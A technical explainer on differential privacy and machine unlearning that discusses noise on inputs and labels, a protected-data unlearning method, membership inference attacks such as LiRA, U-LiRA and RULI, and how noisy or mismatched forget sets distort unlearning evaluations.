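The calculations above assume that the owner draws the noise once and trains on the same noisy copy throughout. Training often takes a hundred epochs, or passes over the whole dataset. If the owner adds new noise to the original data for each epoch, each noisy copy is a separate release and the privacy losses add up. With randomised response at ε = 1, the total can reach ε = 100 after a hundred epochs. Protection weakens because an attacker who has all hundred versions of a patient's answer can take the majority, which is wrong less than once in 100,000 times.

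Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* that their method randomises each label once and reuses the noisy label in every epoch, whereas DP-SGD queries the raw data at each step, and every query uses up some of the privacy budget.

Varying the noise between epochs can help training, and a data owner can do this while keeping the total ε bounded. Erlingsson and colleagues analyse a scheme that creates one permanent noisy answer, discards the original, and draws every later answer from the permanent one. If the permanent answer has ε = 2 and each epoch adds fresh noise at ε = 1, a single epoch's copy has ε of about 0.74, and the total ε for all the copies never exceeds 2.

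### What deletion does to the budget

Deleting a scan doesn't restore the privacy budget already used on it, because people may have saved the models trained on it and can still analyse them. Adding noise to the stored scan after training doesn't help either, since the models learned from the original. The hospital also can't transfer the scan's unused budget to another patient, because the budget is a limit for each record.

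A hospital that sets its training noise to cover the removal of 50 patients can't later extend the same ε to a fifty-first. *Making AI Forget You* points out that the owner has to fix this group size in advance, and that the choice may also reveal something about how many deletions a model has already processed.

Suppose instead that the hospital knew in advance which 50 patients would leave, and added calibrated noise at ε = 1 to their records only. Each of those patients has ε = 1 against anything trained on the data, and the 50 as a group have ε = 50. The other 9,950 patients have no guarantee, because their records contain no added noise. DP defines ε by the least protected record, so the dataset as a whole has no finite ε. A paper that reported ε = 1 for this model would be describing the guarantee for only half a percent of the patients. Training with DP-SGD would give a single finite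 ε that covers everyone, but that guarantee would come from the noise added during training.

### Noise on the labels only

Label DP protects each example's label and treats the input as public. An advertising company, for instance, already knows which adverts it displayed, but who clicked is sensitive. The usual method is randomised response, which keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), where K is the number of possible labels. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, this probability is only 23%. Ghazi and colleagues still reached 60.0% test accuracy from such labels, because the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and partly cancel. At ε = 3, where 69% of the labels are true, accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 95.0% for clean labels.

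Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, found that an attacker who has the images can often recover the labels by running the model on them. This recovered 87% of the CIFAR-10 training labels from one model with ε = 0.1. The model was just as accurate on images it had never seen, so the attack mostly relied on its general ability to classify images. Label DP limits only how much the attacker gains over the best guess from the image alone, and that gain is at most 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. It also can't replace a deletion guarantee on the whole record, because it doesn't protect the image.

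Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, try the reverse, with private inputs and public labels. They add noise to the model's output probabilities at each step and report 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for the best DP-SGD result they cite. Their privacy proof treats the rest of each training step as post-processing of the noisy probabilities. That looks wrong, because post-processing preserves privacy only if later steps don't use the private record again, and the gradient for the weights also depends directly on the image. In a single-layer network, the gradient for each class's weights is the image multiplied by one number, so noise in that number only rescales the image. Unless another argument fills this gap, the reported ε = 1 is unproven.

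### Training on protected data and rolling back

Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, build a deletion method on calibrated input noise. It has three steps:

1. Make a protected copy of the training data, and train a base model on that copy.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the original data to recover accuracy, and deploy the result.
3. When someone asks for deletion, discard the deployed model, go back to the base model, and fine-tune it on the retain set.

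After step 3, the new model depends on the deleted record only through the protected copy, so the record keeps whatever guarantee the copy had. The proof needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss, and the method works for decision trees as well as neural networks. Longer fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't weaken the guarantee. Later deletions don't weaken it either, because every update starts from the same base model and the noise was drawn only once. The proof assumes that nobody knows of links between the deleted and retained records that would let them infer one from the other.

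Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues ran experiments on three tables of personal data and on CIFAR-10. For the images, they averaged each block of 4 × 4 pixels and added Laplace noise to the averages at ε = 1. They trained a ResNet-18 on the resulting images for 100 epochs, deleted a random 5% of the images (2,500), and fine-tuned for five epochs on the rest. The comparison methods included full retraining and the certified unlearning method of Koloskova and colleagues, also at ε = 1. Test accuracy after deletion was 83.17% for their method, 45.91% for certified unlearning and 94.25% for retraining. All three resisted a membership inference attack about equally well.

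More fine-tuning closed much of the gap to retraining. These figures come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from the ones above.

| Epochs on the retain set | Protected-data method | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 87.9% | 52.8% |
| 20 | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| 50 | 92.6% | 70.9% |

A deletion with five epochs took about 24 seconds, compared with 417 for retraining. Protecting the data, training the base model and the first fine-tuning took about 550 seconds, so the method saves time overall from the first deletion.

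### What the ε = 1 covers

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that the deployed model has no formal protection before a deletion, because step 2 uses every original record. Anyone who copied or queried the model before the deletion keeps what they learned. The deployed model did resist attack in the experiments, where at a 1% false positive rate the attack found 1.2% of the training images, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary model. But the deployed model had been trained on the originals for only five epochs, and it was 83.5% accurate, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary model.

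The guarantee for a whole image is also much weaker than ε = 1. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues set the noise to give ε = 1 for a change of up to 16 pixels, which is one block's worth. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, or 64 blocks, so by group privacy a whole image has ε = 64, and up to 192 if each colour channel got its own noise at the same scale. Unlearning needs the whole-image guarantee, because removing a person's photograph means removing all of it. Reaching ε = 1 for the whole image would take at least 64 times as much noise, and the base model would probably learn nothing.

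The labels got no noise. In the tables, the label is whether someone earns over $50,000, has heart disease or has been in financial distress, which may be the fact that the person most wants deleted. The base model trained on the unaltered labels, so strictly speaking the method protects only the other columns.

Those columns have too much noise instead. The income table has 14 attributes besides the label. Because a person's attributes are related, the method has to divide ε = 1 among them, which leaves about 0.07 each. At that level, randomised response would store the true value of a yes-or-no attribute 51.8% of the time, and an age between 0 and 100 would get Laplace noise with a scale of about 1,400 years. The guarantee is strong, but a base model can't learn much from such data. The neural network still reached 85.6% after deletion, slightly above the 85.2% from retraining, so nearly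 all of its accuracy must have come from the five epochs on the original records.

This makes it unclear what the base model contributes. On CIFAR-10 it scored 20.5% before fine-tuning, and guessing gives 10%. The experiments compare the method with 100 epochs of retraining, but not with five epochs from random weights. That shorter run would delete the data exactly, take about as long as the method, and need no ε. Dolgova and Stich raise the same doubt in a thought experiment about certified unlearning. If the short run came close to 83%, the protected data would have added very little.

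The comparison with certified unlearning also involves two different guarantees. For Koloskova and colleagues, ε = 1 covers all 2,500 deleted images together, including their labels, while for the protected-data method it covers 16 pixels of one image. The 37-point gap in accuracy shows that the noise added for certified unlearning badly damages a full ResNet-18 when there is little time to recover, but it doesn't show that protecting the data gives better accuracy for the same privacy.

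Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also varied ε from 0.25 to 300 on the heart disease table, using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They tested the base model before any fine-tuning on original data. Its accuracy rose unevenly from about 46% to 63%, well below the 72% of a model trained on the original records. The attack scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, at every value of ε, compared with about 65% against the model trained on the original records.

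They conclude that even mild noise is enough to suppress the attack. At the upper end, ε = 300, the likelier explanation is that the noise is still not negligible, since the DP guarantee permits almost any leak at that level. Divided over 11 attributes, ε = 300 leaves about 27 each, which means noise of around 4% of each attribute's range, and the nine-point loss in accuracy suggests that this noise made the trees less accurate. The attack also tests the original record, while the model trained on an altered one, so an attacker who allowed for the alteration might do better.

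Jarin and Eshete got a different result when they attacked models trained with input noise on photographs, medical records and loan data. Leakage in their tests rose quickly with the privacy budget, usually starting at about ε = 1.

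## How do experiments test whether data has been removed?

Experiments compare a model after unlearning with models that never trained on the forget set, the records to be removed. If an attacker can't tell the two kinds of model apart, the removal has worked as far as that attacker can detect. The result therefore depends on how good the attack is and on which records the researchers chose to remove. Since 2024, results from stronger attacks and harder forget sets have contradicted several earlier claims of success.

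### The standard experiment

Most papers follow the same steps:

1. Train a model on the full dataset.
2. Choose a forget set: random records, a whole class of images, or records that the researchers expect to be hard to remove.
3. Run the unlearning method, which has to take much less computation than retraining.
4. Retrain from scratch on the retain set.
5. Compare the two models on the forget set, the retain set and a test set of unseen records.

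In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. They report the differences in accuracy on the forget set and in the success of a membership attack, so zero is the best result on both. Their method needs no copy of the forget set. The owner saves the gradient of the whole training set at the end of training and later subtracts the gradient of the retain set, which leaves the gradient of the deleted records. The method then takes one step that raises the loss on those records, resets the weights most involved and fine-tunes on the retain set. When they removed the digit 8 from a model that reads house numbers, the model still output "8" after the single step and switched to "2" only after the reset.

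A membership attack also needs control records, which the model never trained on. In the protocol of *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), forgotten records count as members and control records as non-members. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An attack that gets no information from the model has an AUC of 0.50 and a true positive rate of about 1% at a 1% false positive rate.

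The control records have to resemble the forgotten ones. For this reason, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) leave out the removal of whole classes in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, because a guess made without using the model could then outperform any attack on the model.

### Why wrong answers are no proof of removal

A model retrained without a random forget set still classifies most of that set correctly, because similar records remain in its training data. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 and retrained. The new model correctly classified 94.7% of the removed images and 94.4% of the test set. An unlearned model that gets only 60% of the removed images right is therefore further from the retrained model than one that gets 95%. An attacker can use this unusually low accuracy, which no retrained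 model has, to pick out the forgotten images.

Hayes and colleagues found that too much unlearning can make data in a language model easier to detect. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 300 planted ones, of which 100 were random strings, and then tried to unlearn the planted text. With one method, the attack on the random strings was least successful after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass it worked as well as it had before unlearning. They attribute this to over-unlearning, which changes the model so much that a record stands out, for example because its loss is extremely large.

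When a whole class is removed, the retrained model scores zero on the forget set because it never saw the label. But a company could get the same score by blocking that label, such as "8", without changing the weights.

Matching the accuracy of a model retrained without the removed data is a better target than low accuracy on that data, but two models can have the same average accuracy and still differ on individual records. For example, each could get 85 of 100 removed faces right but miss a different 15.

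### From one threshold to a test for each record

The simplest attack uses one loss threshold for all records and classifies a record as a "member" of the training data if the model's loss on it is below the threshold. Suppose an ordinary scan has a loss of about 0.05 in every model, whether or not the model trained on it. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" has a loss of about 6 in models that never saw it and 2 in an unlearned model. With a threshold of 1, the attack classifies the scan as a member and the cat as a non-member. But the scan's loss is no evidence either way, since it is the same in every model. The cat's loss of 2 is strong evidence that the model once trained on it, but only if we know that 6 is normal for that picture.

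In one extreme case, Fan and colleagues retrained a model without 5,000 images that are easy to classify even without training on them. A simple attack then labelled all 5,000 as training data.

Better attacks train reference models on datasets the attacker chose, so the attacker knows how models respond to records that were and weren't in their training data. The first such attacks, from 2017, pooled the responses to all records and so kept the weakness of a single threshold. LiRA instead compares the tested model's response to a record with the responses of reference models trained with and without that same record.

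That comparison is still wrong for an unlearned model, because the forgotten record was in the training data before it was unlearned. In 2024 Hayes and colleagues adapted the attack into U-LiRA. One group of its reference models trained on the record and then unlearned it, and the other group never trained on it. Like A-LiRA, U-LiRA fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the correct answer and checks which curve better matches the confidence of the model under attack.

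One evaluation of the U-LiRA attack used half of its 10,240 unlearned models as reference models and half as targets, which gave 128 reference models of each kind for every image. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simple attack based on the losses were both right more than 78% of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looked like nearly complete removal, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing on the same models was two to three times larger. One of the two methods, SCRUB, pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set and keeps it close to them on the retain set. The other fine-tunes on the retain set while driving most weights towards zero.

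With every method, some forgotten images became easier to identify than before unlearning. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, so the simple attack was still useful for comparing them, but it greatly overstated how much protection they gave. On PaLM 2, U-LiRA was right at least 80% of the time for the planted private details and false answers, however long the unlearning ran, though each accuracy curve was based on only ten reference models.

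The image models were unusually easy to attack. Hayes and colleagues trained each one on 25,000 images without the usual random flips and shifts, and the models reached only 73% accuracy on unseen images. Naderloui and colleagues ran their own version of U-LiRA on models with at least 88% accuracy. With forget sets from a single class, as in the original study, the attack was right 53.8% of the time against SCRUB and 50.2% against the sparsity method. Part of the leakage measured with U-LiRA in 2024 probably came from models that had memorised too much before unlearning.

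Unlearning alters a model's answers on every record, including records it never saw. U-LiRA compares unlearned models with retrained models that never went through unlearning, so a difference between the groups can come from side effects of the unlearning method. RULI, an attack by Naderloui and colleagues, makes two separate comparisons instead. Its privacy test compares unlearned models that trained on the record with unlearned models that didn't. Its other test compares unlearned models with retrained ones. RULI also estimates the shape of each group's distribution from the data, since unlearning can produce values that don't fit a bell curve.

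On vulnerable images unlearned with the sparsity method, RULI was right 54.4% of the time in the privacy test and 81.1% of the time in the comparison with retraining. An attacker could hardly tell which images the method had removed, but could easily tell its output from that of a retrained model. The privacy test roughly corresponds to the definition of unlearning that uses an empty request.

A company that wants to look compliant could exploit such differences. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite a model that passed one test and failed another. They warn that providers may report only the tests their models pass.

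### How the choice of forget set changes the verdict

Early experiments mostly removed random records, most of which were ordinary and left little trace. Fan and colleagues instead searched for the set of images that a model would still classify most accurately after unlearning. A model retrained without this set classified all of the removed images correctly, and its test accuracy was 94.7%, as good as when a random set was removed.

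The name "worst-case forget set" fits if the aim is to make the model fail on the images in the set. Under the formal definition of unlearning, these images are close to the easiest case, because a model retrained without them behaves just like the original. A method that only fine-tunes the last layers differed from retraining by an average of 0.08 percentage points across four measures.

Methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forget set did badly here. One made the model misclassify 30% of the images, while the retrained model misclassified none. Depending on the method, the simple attack classified 75% to 97% of the forgotten images as never having been in the training data, compared with none for the retrained model. Treating a high percentage as a sign of success would therefore rate the relabelling methods far above retraining.

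If the aim is to remove influence, the records that are hard to remove are those that pushed the model furthest during training. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, measure this with a privacy loss for each record, which sums a term that grows with the length of the record's gradient at each training step. When training includes noise, this total limits how far the distribution of models trained with the record can be from the distribution of models trained without it. They estimated it from 35 saved checkpoints of a single training run.

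One experiment ranked the training images by privacy loss and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, from low to high loss. For each set, the model was fine-tuned on the retain set until it came within 5% of a retrained one. Sets with a higher average privacy loss took more steps, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and with both noisy and ordinary fine-tuning. In the accompanying theory, the number of noisy steps needed for one record grows only with the logarithm of its privacy loss, so multiplying the loss by ten adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

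Ordinary training adds no noise, so the researchers assumed a small amount for models trained that way. The resulting values are useful for ranking records but provide no guarantee. The researchers also tried to bound the privacy loss for a whole forget set, but the bounds were too loose to distinguish sets that took different numbers of steps to unlearn. Their stopping rule used accuracy on the forget set, a simple membership attack and a test based on planted Gaussian noise, so a per-record attack might have required more steps.

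Naderloui and colleagues used the LiRA attack to choose 600 vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, which it easily identified as training data in an ordinary model, and mixed them with 600 that it could not identify. The table compares RULI's success on random forget sets and on the vulnerable images in the mixture. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50% and a TPR of 1%.

| Method | AUC, random | AUC, vulnerable | TPR at 1% FPR, random | TPR at 1% FPR, vulnerable |
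|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA+ | 56% | 76% | 7% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52% | 78% | 4% | 18.5% |
| SCRUB | 52% | 74% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Sparsity | 45% | 57% | 1% | 1.9% |

GA+ first raises the loss on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. When the forget set contained random images, the attack's AUC was only a few points above guessing. The AUC was 61% when the forget set contained only vulnerable images, and 76% when it mixed vulnerable and ordinary ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that this happens because GA+ averages gradients over a batch, so the ordinary images dilute the gradients that would remove the unusual, vulnerable ones. A real batch of deletion requests is likely to be a mixture too.

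These figures come from single runs. Over ten runs, the TPR against SCRUB averaged 11.8%, so individual figures can vary by several points, but the AUC rose for all four methods. The sparsity method resisted the attack, but its model also lost records it was meant to keep. It classified only 45% of the vulnerable images in the retain set correctly, compared with 96% for the retrained model.

### From an attack's success to a lower bound on ε

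Because the limit TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ holds for every attack, an attack that reaches particular rates proves that ε is at least

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

RULI identified 22.75% of the vulnerable images that GA+ had removed, at a false positive rate of 1%. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 3.1, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ does not visibly change it. This is the gap between models that unlearned an image and models that went through the same unlearning without ever having trained on it. A certificate with δ = 0 that kept each of these within ε of the retrained model would allow them to be up to 2ε apart, so the attack would contradict any such certificate with ε below about 1.6.

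That calculation treats the measured rates as exact. Suppose the test had 400 forgotten images and 400 controls, so an FPR of 1% means four false alarms. With 95% confidence intervals, the true FPR could be as high as 2.5% and the true TPR as low as 18.7%. The lower bound then falls from 3.1 to 2.0.

The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, used this conversion as a score in 2023. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report that nearly 1,200 teams took part. They received a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, and had to remove some users' photographs in about a fifth of the time that retraining takes. For each entry, the organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. On every removed photograph they tried many thresholds on the model's confidence, including pairs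 of thresholds for values that bunch in the middle, and kept the largest value of

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) },

where FNR is the share of cases that the attack misses, or 1 − TPR. The second term is the formula above. Each extra 0.5 of ε halved the points that an entry earned for that photograph. The organisers averaged the points and reduced the total if the model was less accurate than a retrained one on the retain set or the test set.

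Several of the top entries beat the older methods. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the weights before repairing the model, and it lost the most points for accuracy. Comparing average accuracy on the forget set is a weak test, since several methods that were equally close to the retrained model's accuracy had very different forgetting scores.

The comparison favours the entries because the entrants tuned their methods to this score and the older methods' designers did not. The organisers also made all 512 unlearned models from one original model to save computation. When they repeated the analysis with new original models, an entry that added little randomness scored higher. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an evaluation defeats the purpose if it takes more computation than retraining, unless its result carries over to new forget sets and datasets. With light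 retuning on a handwriting dataset, only some of the top entries stayed ahead.

### Auditing with fewer models

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, the July 2026 paper that found no leakage from a clipping method by Koloskova and colleagues, sets out a test that needs far fewer models. For methods without a certificate, it works like this on CIFAR-100:

1. Set aside 4,500 images, a tenth of the training data.
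2. Put a random half of them into the training set, train the model, and have the method unlearn that half. The model never sees the other half.
3. Give the auditor the model's outputs, along with its starting weights and the order of the training data. The auditor picks 3,000 of the 4,500 images and guesses which half each belongs to.
4. Repeat the process ten times, after 50 extra runs that show the auditor what to expect, and convert the average number of right guesses into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

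Fine-tuning on the retain set alone gave a lower bound of 81.5. Raising the loss on the forget set and then fine-tuning gave 79.5. By the paper's formula, a bound of 80 requires only about 2,000 right guesses out of 3,000, when random guessing would get about 1,500. These bounds are large because they cover all the forgotten images as a group, and small hints about thousands of images add up. They can't be compared with the 3.1 above, which applies to one image at a time.

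The audit of the clipping method used six batches of 750 images, which leaves only 20 ways to choose the half that goes into training. Each setting used 1,000 preparatory runs and 100 test runs. Even an auditor who was right in all 100 test runs could not have shown an ε above about 3.2, so this audit could not have contradicted the certificates of 10 or 100,000. Its result of zero is still some evidence that little leaked, because large batches should be the easiest to detect. On a simple convex problem, where the certificate should be closer to the true ε, a version of the audit that compares two models found an ε of 0.39 against a certified 1, and 2.5 against a certified 10.

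The main audit also assumes δ = 0. Certificates based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ, so a high bound from this audit would not strictly refute them.

The clearest failure was a Hessian-based method whose proof requires a convex loss. On a neural network, where the proof doesn't hold, it gave a lower bound of 142.5 for a random forget set, the highest in the study. The bound was 10 when the forgotten images came from largely different classes than the retained ones. The type of data also mattered. Raising the loss on the forget set gave a bound of 79.5 on the photographs but 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, where the forget set came from the lines of 33 characters.

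## Why do experiments usually leave the removed data free of noise?

Experiments usually leave the removed records free of noise because noise makes the results hard to interpret. An unlearning test measures the difference between a model that trained on the forget set and one that didn't. Noise in the forget set can shrink that difference, enlarge it, or add another that has nothing to do with training, and a single attack score can't distinguish these effects. Researchers explain some of their design choices, but most of the case against noise follows from how the tests work.

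### What current experiments remove

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on image classifiers. In its unlearning tests, the forget set is either one whole class of CIFAR-100 or a random 5%, 10% or 50% of the training images. The benchmark also includes models trained on wrong labels and models trained with DP-SGD, but in separate experiments. Chen and colleagues change one part of the training process at a time to isolate its effect. They give this reason for keeping noise and unlearning separate as a general design rule, not specifically for forget sets.

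Other recent protocols similarly use existing training records as the data to remove. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* picks a random 2% of the data to forget, along with equal-sized groups of retained and unseen records. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* takes 10% of CIFAR-100, either at random or from largely separate classes. Newatia and colleagues remove a random 10% of the same dataset, or 100 images from one class.

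Newatia and colleagues do study mislabelled and poisoned records, but as a separate task called corrective unlearning. In this task, the model's owner has found only some of the bad records and wants to undo the damage from all of them. The method succeeds if the model gives correct answers on the affected records. After a deletion request, by contrast, the model should answer as the retrained model would, even where that answer is wrong.

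Triantafillou and colleagues list two motives for removing data, and the two tasks reflect them. People may use their right to be forgotten, in which case the data is ordinary. Owners may also want to correct the harm done by mislabelled, outdated or noisy records, and then the noise is the fault to repair. A hospital that adds noise to protect its patients and later receives deletion requests fits neither case.

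A random forget set without noise also has a practical advantage, because theory predicts how a perfect method should score on it. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that a retrained model should be about as accurate on such a set as on the test set. For a forget set of |F| records, the probability that the two accuracies differ by e or more is at most

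2 · exp(−2|F|e²).

With 5,000 images, a gap of 3 percentage points has a probability of at most about one in 4,000. With ten images, the formula gives no useful bound on that probability. The result is an argument against methods that deliberately lower accuracy on the forget set, and it also gives researchers a rough target for that accuracy. Noise removes the target, because noisy images no longer come from the same source as the test images.

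Even researchers who criticize random selection leave the records unchanged. Fan and colleagues chose harder records from the existing training data, as did Naderloui and colleagues. Fan and colleagues also report that scores vary a lot from one random draw to the next.

### A model that is only an average

The effect of noise is easiest to see in a model that is just the mean of its training records. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) uses the same simplification to analyse attacks when the training data comes from two sources.

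Suppose there are 10,000 records, each a list of 10,000 numbers. The numbers vary independently around a centre that the attacker knows, with standard deviation σ, the unit used below. To test a record, the attacker subtracts the centre from both the model and the record, multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the record's score.

1. The squares of a record's entries add up to about 10,000. A training record makes up one ten-thousandth of the mean, so it adds 10,000/10,000 = 1 to its own score.
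2. The other records leave random error in the mean, with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01 per entry. The record has length √10,000 = 100, so this error gives the score a standard deviation of 0.01 × 100 = 1.
3. Unseen records therefore score around 0 and training records around 1. The separation between the two groups is one standard deviation.
4. To flag only 1% of unseen records, the attacker sets the threshold at 2.33. A training record has to land 1.33 standard deviations above its own average to pass, which happens 9% of the time.

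If ten of the records are given random noise with a standard deviation of 3σ before training, each entry of a noisy record has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, so the record adds 10 to its own score. The noisy record has a length of √100,000, or about 316, so the score has a standard deviation of 3.16. The separation is 10/3.16, or about 3.2, and the attack finds 80% of the noisy records. For an attacker who has only the noise, the record adds 9 to the score and the standard deviation is 3, so the separation is 3 and the attack finds 75%.

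The clean originals of those ten records still have a separation of 1, because in 10,000 dimensions random noise is almost perpendicular to any given record and barely affects the clean record's score. If all 10,000 records are noisy, the error in the mean grows by a factor of √10, and the separation for a clean original drops to 1/√10, or about 0.3.

| Records with noise | What the attacker tests | Separation | TPR at 1% FPR |
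|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean record | 1 | 9% |
| Ten | Clean original | 1 | 9% |
| Ten | Noisy copy | 3.2 | 80% |
| Ten | Noise alone | 3 | 75% |
| All | Clean original | 0.3 | 2% |
| All | Noisy copy | 1 | 9% |

After perfect removal, every row falls to 1%, as long as the control records are of the same kind as the records being tested.

### Two versions of each removed record

Adding noise to a record creates a second version of it. Unlearning is defined in terms of the noisy copy, because the model trained on that version, but the patient cares about the original. When ten records carry noise, the attack finds 9% of the originals and 80% of the copies in the same model, so a result means little unless the researchers say which version they tested. The two tests also represent different attackers. A relative might have the patient's original scan, while a thief who broke into the hospital's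 server would have the noisy copy.

Confusing the clean and noisy versions of the data can make a failed removal look successful. Suppose the hospital deletes the ten patients by subtracting their clean originals from the total, even though the model was trained on the noisy copies. The noise then stays in the mean. A test with the originals finds 1%, the same as after retraining, but a test with the noise alone still finds 75%, and a test with the noisy copies finds 70%.

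The opposite mismatch arises when the model was trained on the original data but the unlearning method receives altered copies. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) studies this case using forget sets whose text has been partly masked, rewritten by a language model or watermarked. Only the copy used for unlearning is noisy, so these experiments don't show what happens when a model has trained on noisy records.

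In the average model, subtracting noisy copies removes the originals but adds the noise with a minus sign. The noisy copies then score about 2.8 standard deviations below unseen records. An attack that looks for high scores finds almost none of them, which seems better than retraining, but an attack that looks for low scores finds 70%. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns more generally that once an attack does worse than chance, a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that the records are harder to detect.

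There can also be more than two versions of a record. If the training program draws fresh noise for each of a hundred epochs, the forget set has to include a hundred noisy copies of every record. In the protected-data method of Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, the deployed model is trained on both the noisy version and the original.

### Control records that no longer match

Control records have to resemble the forgotten ones, and they don't if only the forget set has noise. Suppose researchers retrain the average model perfectly without the ten noisy records, then test the noisy copies against clean controls. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the clean controls. Like the controls, the noisy copies score around 0, but their standard deviation is 3.16, so the same threshold flags 23% of them.

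An auditor who converted that result into a lower bound would conclude that ε is at least ln(23/1), or about 3.1. The true value is 0, since the model is the retrained model. The attack gives this result because the copies are noisy, which the auditor would mistake for evidence of training.

This problem is common even without deliberate noise. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined test sets used for membership inference attacks on large pretrained models. Attacks that never consulted the model should have done no better than guessing, but they could tell members from non-members. In some test sets the non-members were newer than the training data, so an attack only had to guess whether a text was written before or after 2023. Matching the two groups on average doesn't fully solve this, because outliers can still differ.

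*FiMMIA* (2025) directly checks whether members and non-members differ. It extracts simple features from each record, such as texture, and trains a small classifier to separate the two groups without using the model under attack. If the groups match, the AUC should be around 50%. Most of the recent text and image benchmarks it tested failed badly. Such a classifier could probably easily separate clean CIFAR-10 images from ones with noise of half the brightness range.

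*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that evaluating an attack properly requires a way to sample records as they would look if the model had never trained on them. Artificial noise is a mild case of this problem because researchers know how they made it and can add the same noise to the controls, but noise such as blur from one hospital's old scanner is harder to reproduce.

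Attacks that adjust each record's score separately reduce the mismatch. In the average model, dividing each score by the length of the tested record puts clean and noisy records on the same scale, and the false result falls from 23% back to 1%. For neural networks, *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly compares the model's confidence in the correct label with the average confidence of four reference models trained only on the retain set. A noisy image that is hard for every model then gets an ordinary score. Four models give only a rough average, though, and the method doesn't correct for images on which the models' confidence varies more than usual.

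### Too little left to remove

Noise calibrated to a small ε causes the opposite problem. In the average model, the squared distance between two typical records is 20,000σ². By Bun and Steinke's formula, noise with a standard deviation of 3σ gives ρ = 20,000/(2 × 9) ≈ 1,111, and so ε ≈ 1,340 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Reducing ε to 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 690σ.

If every record carries noise of that size, the separation for a clean original is 1/690. The attack then finds 1.00% of the training records both before any unlearning and after perfect retraining. Doing nothing, retraining and every method in between get the same score, so the experiment can't rank them. The score is correct, because the noise hides each record, but it would be a mistake to credit the unlearning method with the protection.

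Uncalibrated noise can have much the same effect without giving a useful guarantee. The table shows how many of 1,000 removed records the attack would find on average if a method erased half of each record's influence.

| | Before unlearning | Half removed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92 | 34 | 10 |
| 3σ noise on every record, clean originals tested | 22 | 15 | 10 |

The three cases are easy to tell apart without noise, but with noise the gaps between them are only five to seven records, and chance alone moves each count by three to five. This happens even though the noisy model's ε is about 1,340, which may also help explain why Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues found that attacks did little better than guessing at values of ε up to 300.

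Noise during training has a similar effect, though how large it appears depends on the attack. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, LiRA identified the training examples of an ordinary CIFAR-100 model with 74.2% accuracy, but only 52.0% after DP-SGD training. The accuracy of a simpler attack, which uses a modified measure of the model's uncertainty, fell from 82.0% to 70.3%. Someone who ran only LiRA would conclude that this private model had almost nothing to unlearn. LiRA was probably weaker than usual here because the benchmark uses only five reference models.

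### Noise that makes a record stand out

Adding noise to a few records usually makes those records easier to find. The noisy copies in the average model are over three times as long as ordinary records, so each has a larger effect on the mean. The attack finds 80% of them, compared with 9% of clean ones.

This becomes extreme when only the records to be removed carry calibrated noise. With noise of 690σ on ten records, the attack finds 1.1% of the clean originals, which is close to perfect privacy for the ten patients. But the noise makes the model's error 22 times larger, and an attacker who has the noisy copies can identify all of them. Retraining without the ten records brings the error back to normal. Judged by the attack on the clean originals, there was nothing to remove, even though the model was very different from the retrained one.

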